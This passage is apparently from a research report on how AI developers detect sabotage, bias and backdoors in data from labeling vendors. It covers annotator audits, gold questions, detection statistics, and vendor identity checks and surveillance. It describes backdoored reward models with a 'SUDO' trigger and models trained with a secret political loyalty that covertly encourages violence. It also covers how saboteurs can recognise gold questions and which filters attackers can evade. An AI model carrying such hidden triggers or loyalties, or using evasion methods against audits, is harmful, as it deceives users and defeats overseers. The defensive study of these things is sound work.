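Whether these tests are practical depends on how the vendor spreads the work. If 1,000 annotators share 100,000 comparisons equally, each labels only 100. For its 2022 paper, Anthropic got about 80 percent of its data from roughly 20 crowdworkers. If 100,000 comparisons were divided that way, each of those workers would label about 4,000, enough for the developer to test each of them thoroughly. HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 annotators for 40,476 comparisons, with three to five labels per comparison, which averages between 19 and 32 labels per person. A large workforce limits the damage one annotator can do, but it also leaves the developer with too few labels from each annotator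 to judge their work.

The developer also needs to know who gave each label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few public preference datasets with several labels per item keep those labels separate, and that HelpSteer2 came with combined scores and no annotator identities. A developer who buys only the majority label for each item can't run any of these tests.

### One biased person or a hundred

Counting disagreements between annotators can't expose the partisan group's 100 one-sided labels, even if several annotators label every pair, because colleagues will disagree with those labels no more often than with honest labels on the same pairs. To find them, the developer has to count how often each annotator chose each political side, which it will do only if it thinks to test for political slant.

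Suppose the developer does check whether each annotator always picks the same side. If one person supplied all 100 labels, the count is enough to show a lean, since someone without one would almost never pick the same side 100 times in a row. If ten people supplied ten labels each, each person's run would come up by chance about once in 1,000 attempts, so a check of all 1,000 annotators would flag those ten and perhaps one innocent person.

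If 100 people supplied one label each, no individual's record reveals the tampering. The developer can only pool the 2,000 slanted pairs and notice that one side won 1,050 of them instead of 1,000. Chance alone produces a gap that big about one time in 40, and the developer must already know that honest annotators split evenly. If an independent panel had to relabel the same 2,000 pairs to establish that, the panel's own random variation would make such a gap come up by chance about one time in nine.

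Now suppose the developer doesn't know what to look for and tests each of the 1,000 annotators for 200 possible features, such as favoring a company or a religion. In those 200,000 tests, runs of ten could come up by chance about 200 times, too many for the ten guilty annotators to stand out. A run of 18 would come up by chance less than once, so the lone annotator with 100 one-sided labels would still be noticeable if that slant was among the 200 features. The pooled gap from the hundred-person group would not stand out, because about five other features would have gaps as large.

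A random audit wastes most of the effort here, because only about 100 of the 5,000 audited comparisons are between responses that differ in slant. A developer worried about political slant would do better to draw the whole sample from political comparisons.

### Gold questions

A gold question is a task with a known answer that the vendor or developer mixes into the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question must look like the other tasks and have a nearly certain answer, because a question that splits people evenly can't distinguish a careful annotator from one who clicks at random. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. To find candidates, they select the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six public datasets they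 tested, the model matched the human label in more than 90 percent of the comparisons in its most confident tenth. Experts can then remove doubtful candidates. A developer who uses this method should choose a reward model that has never trained on the vendor's labels, or the answer key may contain the vendor's bias.

Gold questions are an efficient way to catch sabotage. Suppose honest annotators get 2 percent of them wrong, and the developer gives each annotator 50 and flags anyone who misses five or more. This catches about 70 percent of annotators who reverse one label in ten and wrongly flags about three in 1,000 honest annotators. Ordinary double-labeled comparisons would take about 800 per person to achieve the same result.

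In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu and colleagues compared their gold questions with attention checks that told people which option to select. Annotators who got every gold question right were more accurate on ordinary items than those who missed one, and this gap was wider than the same gap for the attention checks.

Adding gold questions reduces uncertainty slowly when annotators' bonuses depend on passing, because annotators do best by putting in just enough effort to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in the result then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a little more than half. If annotators put in a fixed amount of effort, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially with n.

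Workers can also identify gold questions by pooling what they see. Gold questions are scarce, so the same ones reach many workers, while an ordinary item reaches only a few. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, describes a browser plug-in that sends what each worker sees to a shared server, which infers which items are probably gold. The plug-in worked even when the requester randomized the questions or generated them automatically.

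By a rough calculation, ten colluding annotators, or one person with ten accounts, could identify most of the gold questions they see. Suppose a vendor has 200 gold questions and shows each of its 1,000 annotators 20 of them, along with 100 ordinary comparisons that each go to three people. If ten annotators compare their items, each will find that someone else in the group has also seen about 12 of their 20 gold questions, but only about two of their 100 ordinary comparisons. An item that at least two of them have seen is therefore gold nearly nine times in ten.

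In Checco and colleagues' experiment, people who used the plug-in spent more time on the suspected gold questions but didn't neglect the rest, so the overall quality of their work rose. But they presumably wanted to get paid. A saboteur could use the same tool to answer the gold questions carefully and reverse the labels on everything else.

An annotator who wants to shift a model's politics can answer every gold question honestly and get full marks, because no one can write a gold question about an evenly contested subject without deciding which side is right.

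### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way of working out the true answers behind patients' inconsistent records, and their method has since become a standard tool for combining crowd labels. It assumes that every item has one right answer, which nobody knows, and that each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer when a particular answer is right. The method estimates the answers and the matrices together:

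1. Guess the right answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with those guesses and fill in their confusion matrix.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to annotators whose matrices look reliable.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the numbers settle.

In this example, three annotators label the same large set of comparisons. Ana is right 90 percent of the time, Ben 80 percent, and Cy 20 percent, because he deliberately reverses most of his choices. To keep the arithmetic simple, each has a single accuracy rate instead of a full confusion matrix.

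| Stage | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the majority vote | 84% | 90% | 42% |
| After one recalculation | 83% | 89% | 28% |
| After two | 84% | 87% | 24% |
| After three | 86% | 84% | 22% |
| Where the estimates settle | 90% | 80% | 20% |

The majority vote overestimates Ben's accuracy, but the errors shrink as Cy's vote loses influence. In step 3, a vote from an annotator with accuracy a multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by a/(1 − a). Ana's vote multiplies the odds by 9 and Ben's by 4. Cy's multiplies them by 1/4, so his vote for y counts as evidence for z. A saboteur who consistently reverses labels is therefore easy to find, and the developer can also recover the information in the saboteur's labels.

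The same records would fit equally well if Ana were right 10 percent of the time, Ben 20 percent and Cy 80 percent. The method avoids that result only because it starts from the majority vote. If saboteurs outnumber honest annotators on the items they share, the method treats the saboteurs' answers as correct and gives the honest annotators low accuracy estimates.

The method also assumes that annotators make errors independently. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that, given the right answer, one annotator's mistake must not help predict another's. Colluders violate this assumption, and so does a shared but sincere bias, such as a liking for long answers, which the method will count as accuracy. When many annotators share few labeled items, as in HelpSteer3, the data may not determine the estimates.

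Preference labels are harder to audit because a comparison that divides people evenly has no right answer. An honest annotator with unusual tastes gets a low score, while a manipulator who is accurate on everything except one subject gets a high one. Even when the problem is ordinary noise rather than manipulation, removing low-scoring annotators may help little. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but excluding the workers who agreed least did not help.

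*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes a related method that needs neither overlap nor gold questions. It is designed for chatbot users, who each judge answers to their own prompts. Each pair contains one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and careful readers should choose the stronger model's answer more often. If they did so 70 percent of the time, about 35 labels would usually be enough to identify someone choosing at random. A vendor could use this method to find careless contractors with little extra labeling, but it would miss a manipulator who altered only a few labels.

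### Annotators who consult a chatbot

Reviewers can look for signs of chatbot use in written work, but a preference label has no wording to inspect, so the only evidence is in the pattern of choices. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which as many as 40 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarizing task. That figure is weak evidence about today's better-paid experts, who have more to lose but also have much better chatbots.

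Annotators tend to agree more when they use a chatbot. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people tag quotations from community discussions by theme, with or without suggestions from a chatbot. Without suggestions, all five annotators of a quotation applied 8 percent of the themes that GPT-4 would have proposed. When GPT-4's themes were already highlighted on the form, all five applied 38 percent of them. One theme, about basing decisions on data, was applied to 19 quotations instead of 4 when annotators saw the suggestions as text.

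The check questions in the same experiment did not detect this. Annotators failed 11.6 percent of them overall, with no significant difference between those who had suggestions and those who didn't. The form offered the suggestions openly, so the annotators weren't cheating, but someone who secretly asks a chatbot would probably follow it at least as closely. They would usually pass gold questions too, because a chatbot can usually answer a question whose answer is nearly certain.

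Agreement with careful humans isn't a reliable test of an annotator's work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with the original human coders about as often as those coders agreed with one another, while crowdworkers agreed with them less. A vendor who ranked annotators by agreement might therefore promote those who copy from a chatbot over those who do the labeling themselves. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found that a model's labels agreed very highly with one another when it was prompted repeatedly, but the paper warns that this consistency doesn't mean the labels are good.

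Dawid and Skene's method can fail badly when most annotators copy the same source. Suppose two of three annotators copy the same chatbot, which is right 70 percent of the time, and the third works honestly and is right 80 percent of the time. Because the copiers always form the majority, the method estimates that they are right every time and that the honest annotator is right only 62 percent of the time. Further rounds don't change these estimates.

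Zhang, Pang and colleagues used 10,461 real preference comparisons, about 180 per labeler, to test ways of detecting cheating labelers. They replaced some labelers with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, clicked at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. They then measured how often each method ranked a real labeler above a cheat; guessing would score 0.5. Plain agreement averaged 0.65 and Dawid and Skene's method 0.68. In the worst tenth of trials, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.41 or less, which means it tended to rank the cheats higher.

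Their own method scored 0.85. The developer first asks a chatbot the same questions, then credits annotators only for agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain. In many cases, asking the chatbot half the questions was enough to beat a similar method that ignored the chatbot. The method works best when the developer picks the same chatbot the cheating annotators used, and it can miss annotators who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's.

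### What sampling catches

| Kind of data | What an audit sample can do |
|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Measures it well, and it accounts for most of the disputes |
| Carelessness | Finds it with a few dozen gold questions per person, unless the annotator asks a chatbot |
| Systematic bias | Finds it only if outside raters relabel the data and the developer tests the right feature |
| Manipulation | Finds it if a few people supply the labels and the developer tests the right subject |
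| Sabotage | Finds frequent reversals, unless the saboteur can recognize the gold questions or has enough accomplices |
| Backdoor | Finds an odd trigger if the auditor reads the prompts as well as the labels |

Detecting systematic bias requires outside raters because a vendor's own reviewers probably share the bias. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data, but it hired them through the same vendors. Developers should also compare the two groups' labels item by item. In *Whose Gold?*, crowdworkers and experts disagreed substantially about the same answers but ranked six models in the same order, so comparing only the rankings would have shown no difference between the groups.

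Sampling can't reveal comparisons the vendor discarded. If an intruder edited the labels, the statistics would make the innocent annotators whose names were on them look responsible.

Backdoors are the only kind of deliberate tampering that a random sample should often catch, because the trigger appears in the text. A random 5 percent sample of the comparisons used to put Rando and Tramèr's backdoor into a chatbot would include about 106 prompts ending in "SUDO", which any attentive reader would question. An auditor who only rechecked the labels might miss the pattern, and a trigger such as "What do you think?" would look natural even to an auditor who read all the text.

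Poisoned demonstrations are fewer but easier to judge individually. If 100 of 100,000 are bad, a 5 percent audit will include about five and has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. The auditor may well correct each as an isolated mistake, which leaves about 95 in the data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 20 were enough to make a backdoor work half the time, so an auditor who finds one strange demonstration should search the rest of the dataset for similar ones before the developer trains on any of it.

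## Automated checks on delivered data and on the trained model

Reading every item in a large delivery takes too long, so developers need software to do most of the searching. They can run it on the data before training, while they can still remove bad items. They can also run it on the trained model to see how the data affected it, but this works only if they test the right subject or enter the right trigger.

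### Checking labels with a model that never saw them

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) describes an experiment on checking labels against FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes labels but leaves every training picture untouched. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and trained a small network with 1,500 of the labels (3 percent) flipped. When they added a faint wave pattern to new photographs of trucks, the network classified 99.7 percent of them as deer. Its accuracy on normal photographs fell by only about three percentage points.

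Dey and Islam used a simple detector to look for the flipped labels. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called its features, and similar photographs get similar lists. For each photograph, the detector finds the 20 neighbors with the most similar features and counts how many have a different label. A photograph labeled "cat" is suspicious if most of these neighbors are labeled "dog".

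They scored the detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The result depended on which network supplied the features. In an attack that made dogs pass for cats, the scores were:

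| Network that supplied the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The small network, trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw these labels | 0.967 |
| The small network, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since a developer who had the correct labels wouldn't need a detector. It rules out the explanation that the small network was too weak. A network trained on the false labels learns to group the mislabeled dogs with the cats, so the detector doesn't flag them.

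A better AUROC did not always lead to a safer model. Dey and Islam compared Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, with an audit that measures how far each photograph is from the average of its category. On the dog and cat attack, Confident Learning had the slightly higher AUROC, 0.959 against 0.951. They deleted the 2,728 photographs each method found most suspicious and retrained the network. The backdoor still worked 67 percent of the time after Confident Learning and 26 percent after the other audit. AUROC measures how well a method ranks the whole dataset, but a developer deletes only the top of the ranking, and Confident Learning's top 2,728 photographs included far fewer of the flipped labels.

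Deleting data can also make the trained network less accurate. SPECTRE, the defense recommended in the FLIP paper, searches the poisoned network's features. Against the truck attack, it deleted 20 percent of the photographs and cut the backdoor's success rate to 1 percent. The category-average audit, using DINOv2, deleted 6 percent, cut the success rate to 0.2 percent and left a more accurate network.

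That audit was also easy to evade. When an attacker chose labels to evade it, the audit found 1.4 percent of the flips, while the cruder neighbor count found 58.5 percent. Yet a network retrained after filtering with the neighbor count was at most marginally safer. Developers should therefore judge a filter by retraining on the data it keeps, and should not tell vendors which filter they use.

### How far this carries over to preference data

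Dey and Islam tested one dataset of photographs, one kind of network and one working trigger, and DINOv2 had probably been trained on many similar pictures. Their main lesson still seems likely to apply to preference labels, so the developer should use a reward model that has never trained on the vendor's labels, as when choosing gold questions.

The high scores probably won't carry over to preference comparisons, because many of them, unlike photographs of dogs, have no correct label. Suppose a check flags labels that conflict with an independent reward model's scores, and it flags 25 percent of honest labels and 75 percent of reversed ones, for an AUROC of 0.75. In a batch of 100,000 comparisons with 3,000 reversed, it would flag 24,250 honest labels and 2,250 reversed ones. Deleting them all would cut the reversed share from 3 percent to 1 percent but remove more than a quarter of the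 data. Most of the deleted labels would be sincere minority opinions, which Ali and colleagues found worth keeping.

Results on photographs suggest the same difficulty. Dey and Islam's best audit removed the backdoor completely when the attack confused trucks with deer, which look nothing alike, but it left about a quarter of the attack's success when the attack confused dogs with cats or cars with trucks. Two competent answers to the same question are usually closer to the second case, because they resemble each other.

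Testing the reward model after training is a poor substitute for checking its labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped between 0 and 50 percent of the labels in the HH-RLHF preference dataset and found that the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers was a poor indicator of the swaps. The average gap between its scores for better and worse answers did shrink, but halving the gap required swapping 16 percent of the labels for one model and 33 percent for another, which is more than a saboteur working alone would supply.

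### Using the reward model's internal features

A developer can also look inside a reward model to see what it learns from different comparisons. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognizable ideas, such as discriminatory content.

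Shi and colleagues trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They looked for the features whose activity differed most between chosen and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate how relevant each was to safety, and kept 32. They then scored every comparison. The score is higher when the chosen answer activates the safe features more strongly, and the unsafe ones less strongly, than the rejected answer does. A low score suggests that the model would learn little about safety from the label, or learn the wrong thing.

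Removing the lowest-scoring 4 percent of comparisons and retraining raised the smaller model's accuracy on a safety test from 92.3 to 94.2 percent, and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5 percent. Removing a random 4 percent instead gave 93.0 and 94.3 percent. Removing more than the lowest-scoring 4 percent helped less, probably because it also deleted unusual but useful comparisons.

These gains are small, and they come from cleaning data that nobody had deliberately poisoned. The scores also depend on a reward model trained on the same comparisons it scores, an arrangement that failed in the photograph experiments. Some of the comparisons came from WildGuardMix, which labels every refusal as unharmful, so the scores may favor anything worded like a refusal. An attacker could also use the method. When Shi and colleagues flipped the 5 percent of labels with the highest scores, the smaller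 model's safety accuracy fell to 72 percent while its accuracy on ordinary chat held steady. Developers who use such scores should protect them as carefully as the data.

Sparse features can also expose a backdoor in a reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a reward model with the "SUDO" backdoor that Rando and Tramèr introduced. A simple classifier could use the features to tell normal inputs from those that reversed the model's preference, which looked nearly the same in the model's raw activity. But the classifier needed training examples of both kinds, so this approach suits a developer who already has some triggered inputs.

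### Having a language model read the data

Demonstrations contain far more evidence of tampering than labels do, and a language model can read all of them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested this on data meant to give a model a secret loyalty, which makes it covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group while otherwise behaving normally.

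Researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act, for instance through political violence. In others, the user showed no such views or a different politician would have benefited, and the model refused. The trained models encouraged the user in about 70 percent of new conversations where the user's extreme views would benefit the chosen politician, and in no more than 2.5 percent of conversations designed to look similar.

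Lamerton and Roger then trained three more models in which poisoned conversations made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the data and ordinary chats made up the rest. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 percent of the intended conversations at every level. Individual annotators may be less of a danger than these results suggest, because each model was trained on poisoned conversations about 48,000 times. A simple backdoor with a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples in the same setup. Teaching a model a flexible goal seems to require a large share of a vendor's output.

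As a test of whether a developer could have caught the poison, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated how concerning each of 100 random conversations from each mixture was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of data poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Rated 5 and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6.25 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |

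The sample is small, but the monitor appears to have given its top rating to about 40 percent of the poisoned conversations and 2 percent of the harmless ones. If those rates held for 100,000 conversations with 100 poisoned, the monitor would flag about 40 poisoned conversations and 2,000 harmless ones. A reviewer spending five minutes on each would need about 170 hours. That is a lot of work but possible, and after confirming a few cases, reviewers could use the provenance record to find everything else the same person wrote.

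The rates would probably be worse for subtler tampering, since a conversation that urges political violence is easy to recognize, and for red-team data, in which harmful requests are normal. Some poisoned data passes even filters built with good knowledge of the attack.

### Testing the finished model's behavior

The same models were much harder to catch after training. Lamerton and Roger used black-box audits, in which the auditor can prompt a model and read its answers but can't see inside it. They asked the models directly about hidden goals, began answers for the models to continue, and tried three other techniques, collecting 30 answers with each. They also ran Petri, a tool in which an AI system holds long test conversations with the model, 20 times at each of five levels of knowledge.

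| What the auditor knew | Result |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | No detections |
| Models can have secret loyalties | No detections |
| Also which kind of user sets off the behavior | No detections |
| Also which politician benefits, but not which kind of user | Direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17 percent of answers |
| Both the politician and the kind of user | Petri brought out the behavior in 40 to 50 percent of audits |

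The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because an untrained copy of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its audits at that level. An auditor would therefore need to compare the suspect model with a clean one. The models trained on diluted data were even harder to catch, showing the behavior in only 3 of 60 audits with full information. Lamerton and Roger suspect that their training made the behavior unusually narrow, which would also make it less useful to an attacker.

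### Searching for triggers

If the attacker used a fixed phrase as the trigger, the developer can try to reconstruct it. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition to do this. The organizers poisoned five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with its own secret trigger, and offered $7,000 in prizes for finding strings that made the models' answers as harmful as possible. They received 12 valid submissions. One team recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and came within one character of another.

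The two best teams compared the models with one another. A language model stores a list of numbers for every word fragment in its vocabulary, and training on a trigger changes the numbers for the trigger's fragments. All five models started from the same original, so the fragments whose numbers differed most between models were good candidates for the trigger. Rando and colleagues point out that a real developer is unlikely to have several such models, each with a different backdoor. They had also poisoned 25 percent of the data to make the backdoors strong, five times as much as Rando and Tramèr had needed.

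The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Starting in 2020, teams built detectors and tested them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters. It is fast but gets much worse as models grow, and works best with clean models for reference. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behavior to the input that causes it. It needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

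Detectors kept raising false alarms because ordinary models also learn accidental shortcuts that act like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data learned a shortcut of this sort and misbehaved when a question resembled insecure code. A developer would want to fix such a flaw, but it would be wrong to treat it as evidence against a vendor.

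Detectors also did much worse on some weak backdoors. In one language-model round, the four best detectors had perfect AUROC scores on models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. On a small set of models with less reliable triggers, some of these four scored much lower, and the worst did no better than guessing. A contractor who can poison only a little data may well produce a weak backdoor, which is still useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly.

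Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor with certainty without damaging the model, and that large language models have too many possible triggers for traditional detectors to handle. A developer who finds a backdoor may therefore do better to retrain from a version saved before the bad batch arrived than to repair the model. The program mostly left out methods for finding poisoned data and did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

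### Comparing models trained with and without a batch

Developers, unlike outside auditors, can train a model twice, once with a vendor's batch and once without it. Any consistent difference between the two models must come from the batch, so developers have much less to search when they look for tampering.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) automates a similar comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version. In the attack it studies, the trigger is a whole type of task. For example, a poisoned model might mention a certain name whenever someone asks for a short poem. The method measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's next-word probabilities on each of 141 tasks and picks the three with the largest changes. It then collects answers from both models and looks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's.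 It reports poisoning if one such phrase appears in at least 60 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method worked across a range of settings and raised few false alarms on clean models. Detection was more reliable when the attack was stronger, so a phrase planted in a fifth of the answers would fall below the detection threshold. The method also assumes that the auditor's list of tasks includes the poisoned one. Because it looks for repeated words, it wouldn't find a slant that is worded differently each time.

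Fine-tuning on clean data also changes a model, so a version trained on everything except the suspect batch is a better reference than the base model. The comparison can still mislead. If poisoned items from the same source arrived through two vendors, and either set was enough to plant the behavior, leaving out either vendor's batch alone would change little, and both vendors would look innocent.

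Influence functions estimate how the finished model would have changed without a particular training example, without retraining it for each one. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested them on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a public dataset in which some labels had been flipped to favor long or flattering answers. Influence functions detected the flipped labels better than every method the paper compared them with.

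*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) reports that briefly retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out hidden behaviors, even when the examples don't closely match those behaviors. The method needs neither the trigger nor a second training run on the vendor's data. So far it has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has yet compared it thoroughly with other audits.

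### What the checks cost

Checking the data is usually the cheapest option. In Dey and Islam's experiment, running DINOv2 over all 50,000 photographs took 8 percent of the time needed to train the network once. SPECTRE took a full extra training run because it can't start until the poisoned network exists. For text, a monitoring model that costs $1 per million tokens could read 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each for about $100. The 170 hours of human review would cost $17,000 at $100 an hour, so false alarms are the main expense.

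Training with and without each batch costs much more. A developer with ten vendors needs eleven runs, one with all the data and ten that each leave out one vendor, and more if it repeats runs to separate a vendor's effect from random variation. Using a small model as a stand-in could save money. This seems reasonable for poisoned demonstrations, since Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of them whatever the model's size. It is riskier for preference labels, whose effect varies more between models.

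Testing a model's behavior costs little per question, but the number of possible questions has no limit. Suppose an auditor suspects a secret loyalty and lists 100 possible beneficiaries and 100 conditions that might trigger it. Testing each combination in 20 conversations would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive, though a large developer could perhaps afford it. The greater difficulty is that the list must include the right combination. Even if it does, 20 conversations would miss the behavior about 36 percent of the time if the model showed it in 5 percent of conversations, as the diluted models did.

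Given these costs, it makes sense to check every delivery with an independent model and save the extra training runs for batches that look suspicious or cover sensitive subjects. Behavior tests are still the best way to find an ordinary slant. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing both the data and the model, and monitoring the model in use so that the developer can block harmful actions as they happen. Monitoring can work even if the developer hasn't found the poison beforehand, but the developer has to recognize the harm, which is easier when an agent sends private data to an unknown server than when a chatbot slightly favors one law firm.

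## How developers vet and monitor vendors

Developers can check data and models after the vendor has done the work. They can also vet the people who will do it, and organize the work so that a dishonest person can't change much. Developers keep their contracts with vendors secret, so outsiders know little about the vetting, and most of what they know comes from the terms that vendors set for their own workers.

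### What is known about current practice

Large companies usually vet a vendor with a contract, a security questionnaire and an outside auditor's report. The questionnaires tend to cover encryption, passwords and how quickly the vendor will report a breach. A SOC 2 report, the usual audit report for American technology vendors, always covers security, but the vendor chooses whether to include "processing integrity", meaning that its systems handle data completely, accurately and with authorization. Even the processing integrity section tests the vendor's systems, so a vendor could pass while its annotators slanted their labels.

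Developers presumably vet their labeling vendors, and Meta dropped Mercor after a security review. But no major developer appears to publish what it requires of these vendors. Supplier codes of conduct, such as Google's, mostly deal with labor conditions, safety, the environment and bribery. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on dangerous abilities a model might acquire and on preventing theft of its parameters. Even the risk reports that Delaney and colleagues propose would leave out nearly every annotator, because few have privileged access.

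Some of developers' silence about how they check vendors' data is sensible, because an attacker who knows a developer's filters can write data that passes them. But a developer could safely disclose what share of its post-training data comes from its largest vendor, or whether the same person may both write a prompt and rank the answers to it.

Vendors are more open about how they check annotators. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers Outlier and its other contributor sites, allows Scale and the verification firm Persona to collect a government ID, selfies and video when someone signs up and "at regular intervals thereafter", and to use them to measure the person's face. Scale keeps the face measurements for up to two years after the person last uses the service, but sets no fixed limit for the ID, images and recordings. The policy describes background checks only for contributors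 who opt in. Scale may also give a customer, such as an AI developer, an annotator's name, location and work history, to match people to projects or show that it has confirmed their identity.

Many vendors also monitor annotators while they work. On some Outlier projects, Scale takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video, according to Popular AI. Meridial's *Privacy Policy* allows it to record the worker's whole screen and use their camera to check their face, track their eyes and confirm that they are present. Reviewers then check some of the finished work, mostly for signs of chatbot use.

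### The case for identity checks

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in worker accounts that explains much of this checking. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through an account registered in Spain. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade such accounts. A man calling himself Felix offered to open an Outlier account with a reporter's Spanish phone number and ID. He hid his location with a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home. Felix said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. Another contact, Mugo, said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

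These people had reasons to boast, and some were swindlers, including one who took $100 from the reporters for an account and never handed it over. But the method is plausible, and a single identity check can't stop it, because a real person can pass the check with real documents and then give someone else the password. Repeated face checks make this harder, since the account's owner has to be available each time.

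The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people doing the tasks were the ones who had signed up. A spokesperson didn't answer directly but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before working, and that Outlier investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them as necessary.

Most buyers of these accounts seem to want the wages, not influence over the model. But someone who wanted to tamper with the model could buy accounts the same way. If Mugo's 40 accounts had been among 1,000 on a project that assigned tasks at random, he would have supplied 4 percent of the labels on every subject. The partisan group in the earlier example needed 5 percent of the labels on politically slanted answers.

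### The case against watching annotators so closely

On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, including two in Austria. The complaints concern advertising and analytics trackers on workers' devices, repeated face scans, and requests for personal data that noyb says Scale never answered (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). According to Popular AI, researchers found as many as 19 trackers and said the activity records could be used to replay a work session. None of the four authorities has ruled yet, and they could reach different conclusions because Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator leads the case.

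Scale told The Register, a technology news site, that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It told Reuters that verification and monitoring prevent fraud, protect clients' confidentiality and ensure accurate pay, and that it doesn't sell contributors' personal data. But Popular AI notes that for screen monitoring, Scale relies on its "legitimate interests", which is a separate legal ground from consent under EU law. Contributors may refuse monitoring, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

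In noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, the sociologist Thomas Le Bonniec argues that people in the EU would find such surveillance unacceptable in any other job. That objection is stronger for trackers linked to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook than for face scans, which at least address the trade in accounts. The trackers have no obvious part in that, and Scale AI says it shares personal information with advertising networks for marketing. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asked, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" Developers might ask the same question, since they go to some trouble to keep their projects secret.

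Screen monitoring can catch an annotator who pastes tasks into a chatbot, but it can't detect a dishonest label, because the screenshot looks the same whether or not the annotator believes the answer they marked as better is better. At one screenshot a minute, 1,000 people working six hours a day produce 360,000 screenshots a day, so software has to review most of them. Under Outlier's rules, the software's detections can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

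Monitoring contractors also creates records worth stealing. *Mercor Data Breach*, the law firm Hausfeld's summary of its class action, alleges that the stolen data included background checks, facial data and screenshots of contractors' personal devices taken by the monitoring program Insightful. The firm also alleges that Mercor built profiles of workers for clients to review, and that workers couldn't meaningfully see, correct or challenge them. Katherine Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that plaintiffs also say Mercor shared its monitoring data with clients. Mercor "strongly disputes" the claims and says it complies with all relevant laws, according to The Jerusalem Post.

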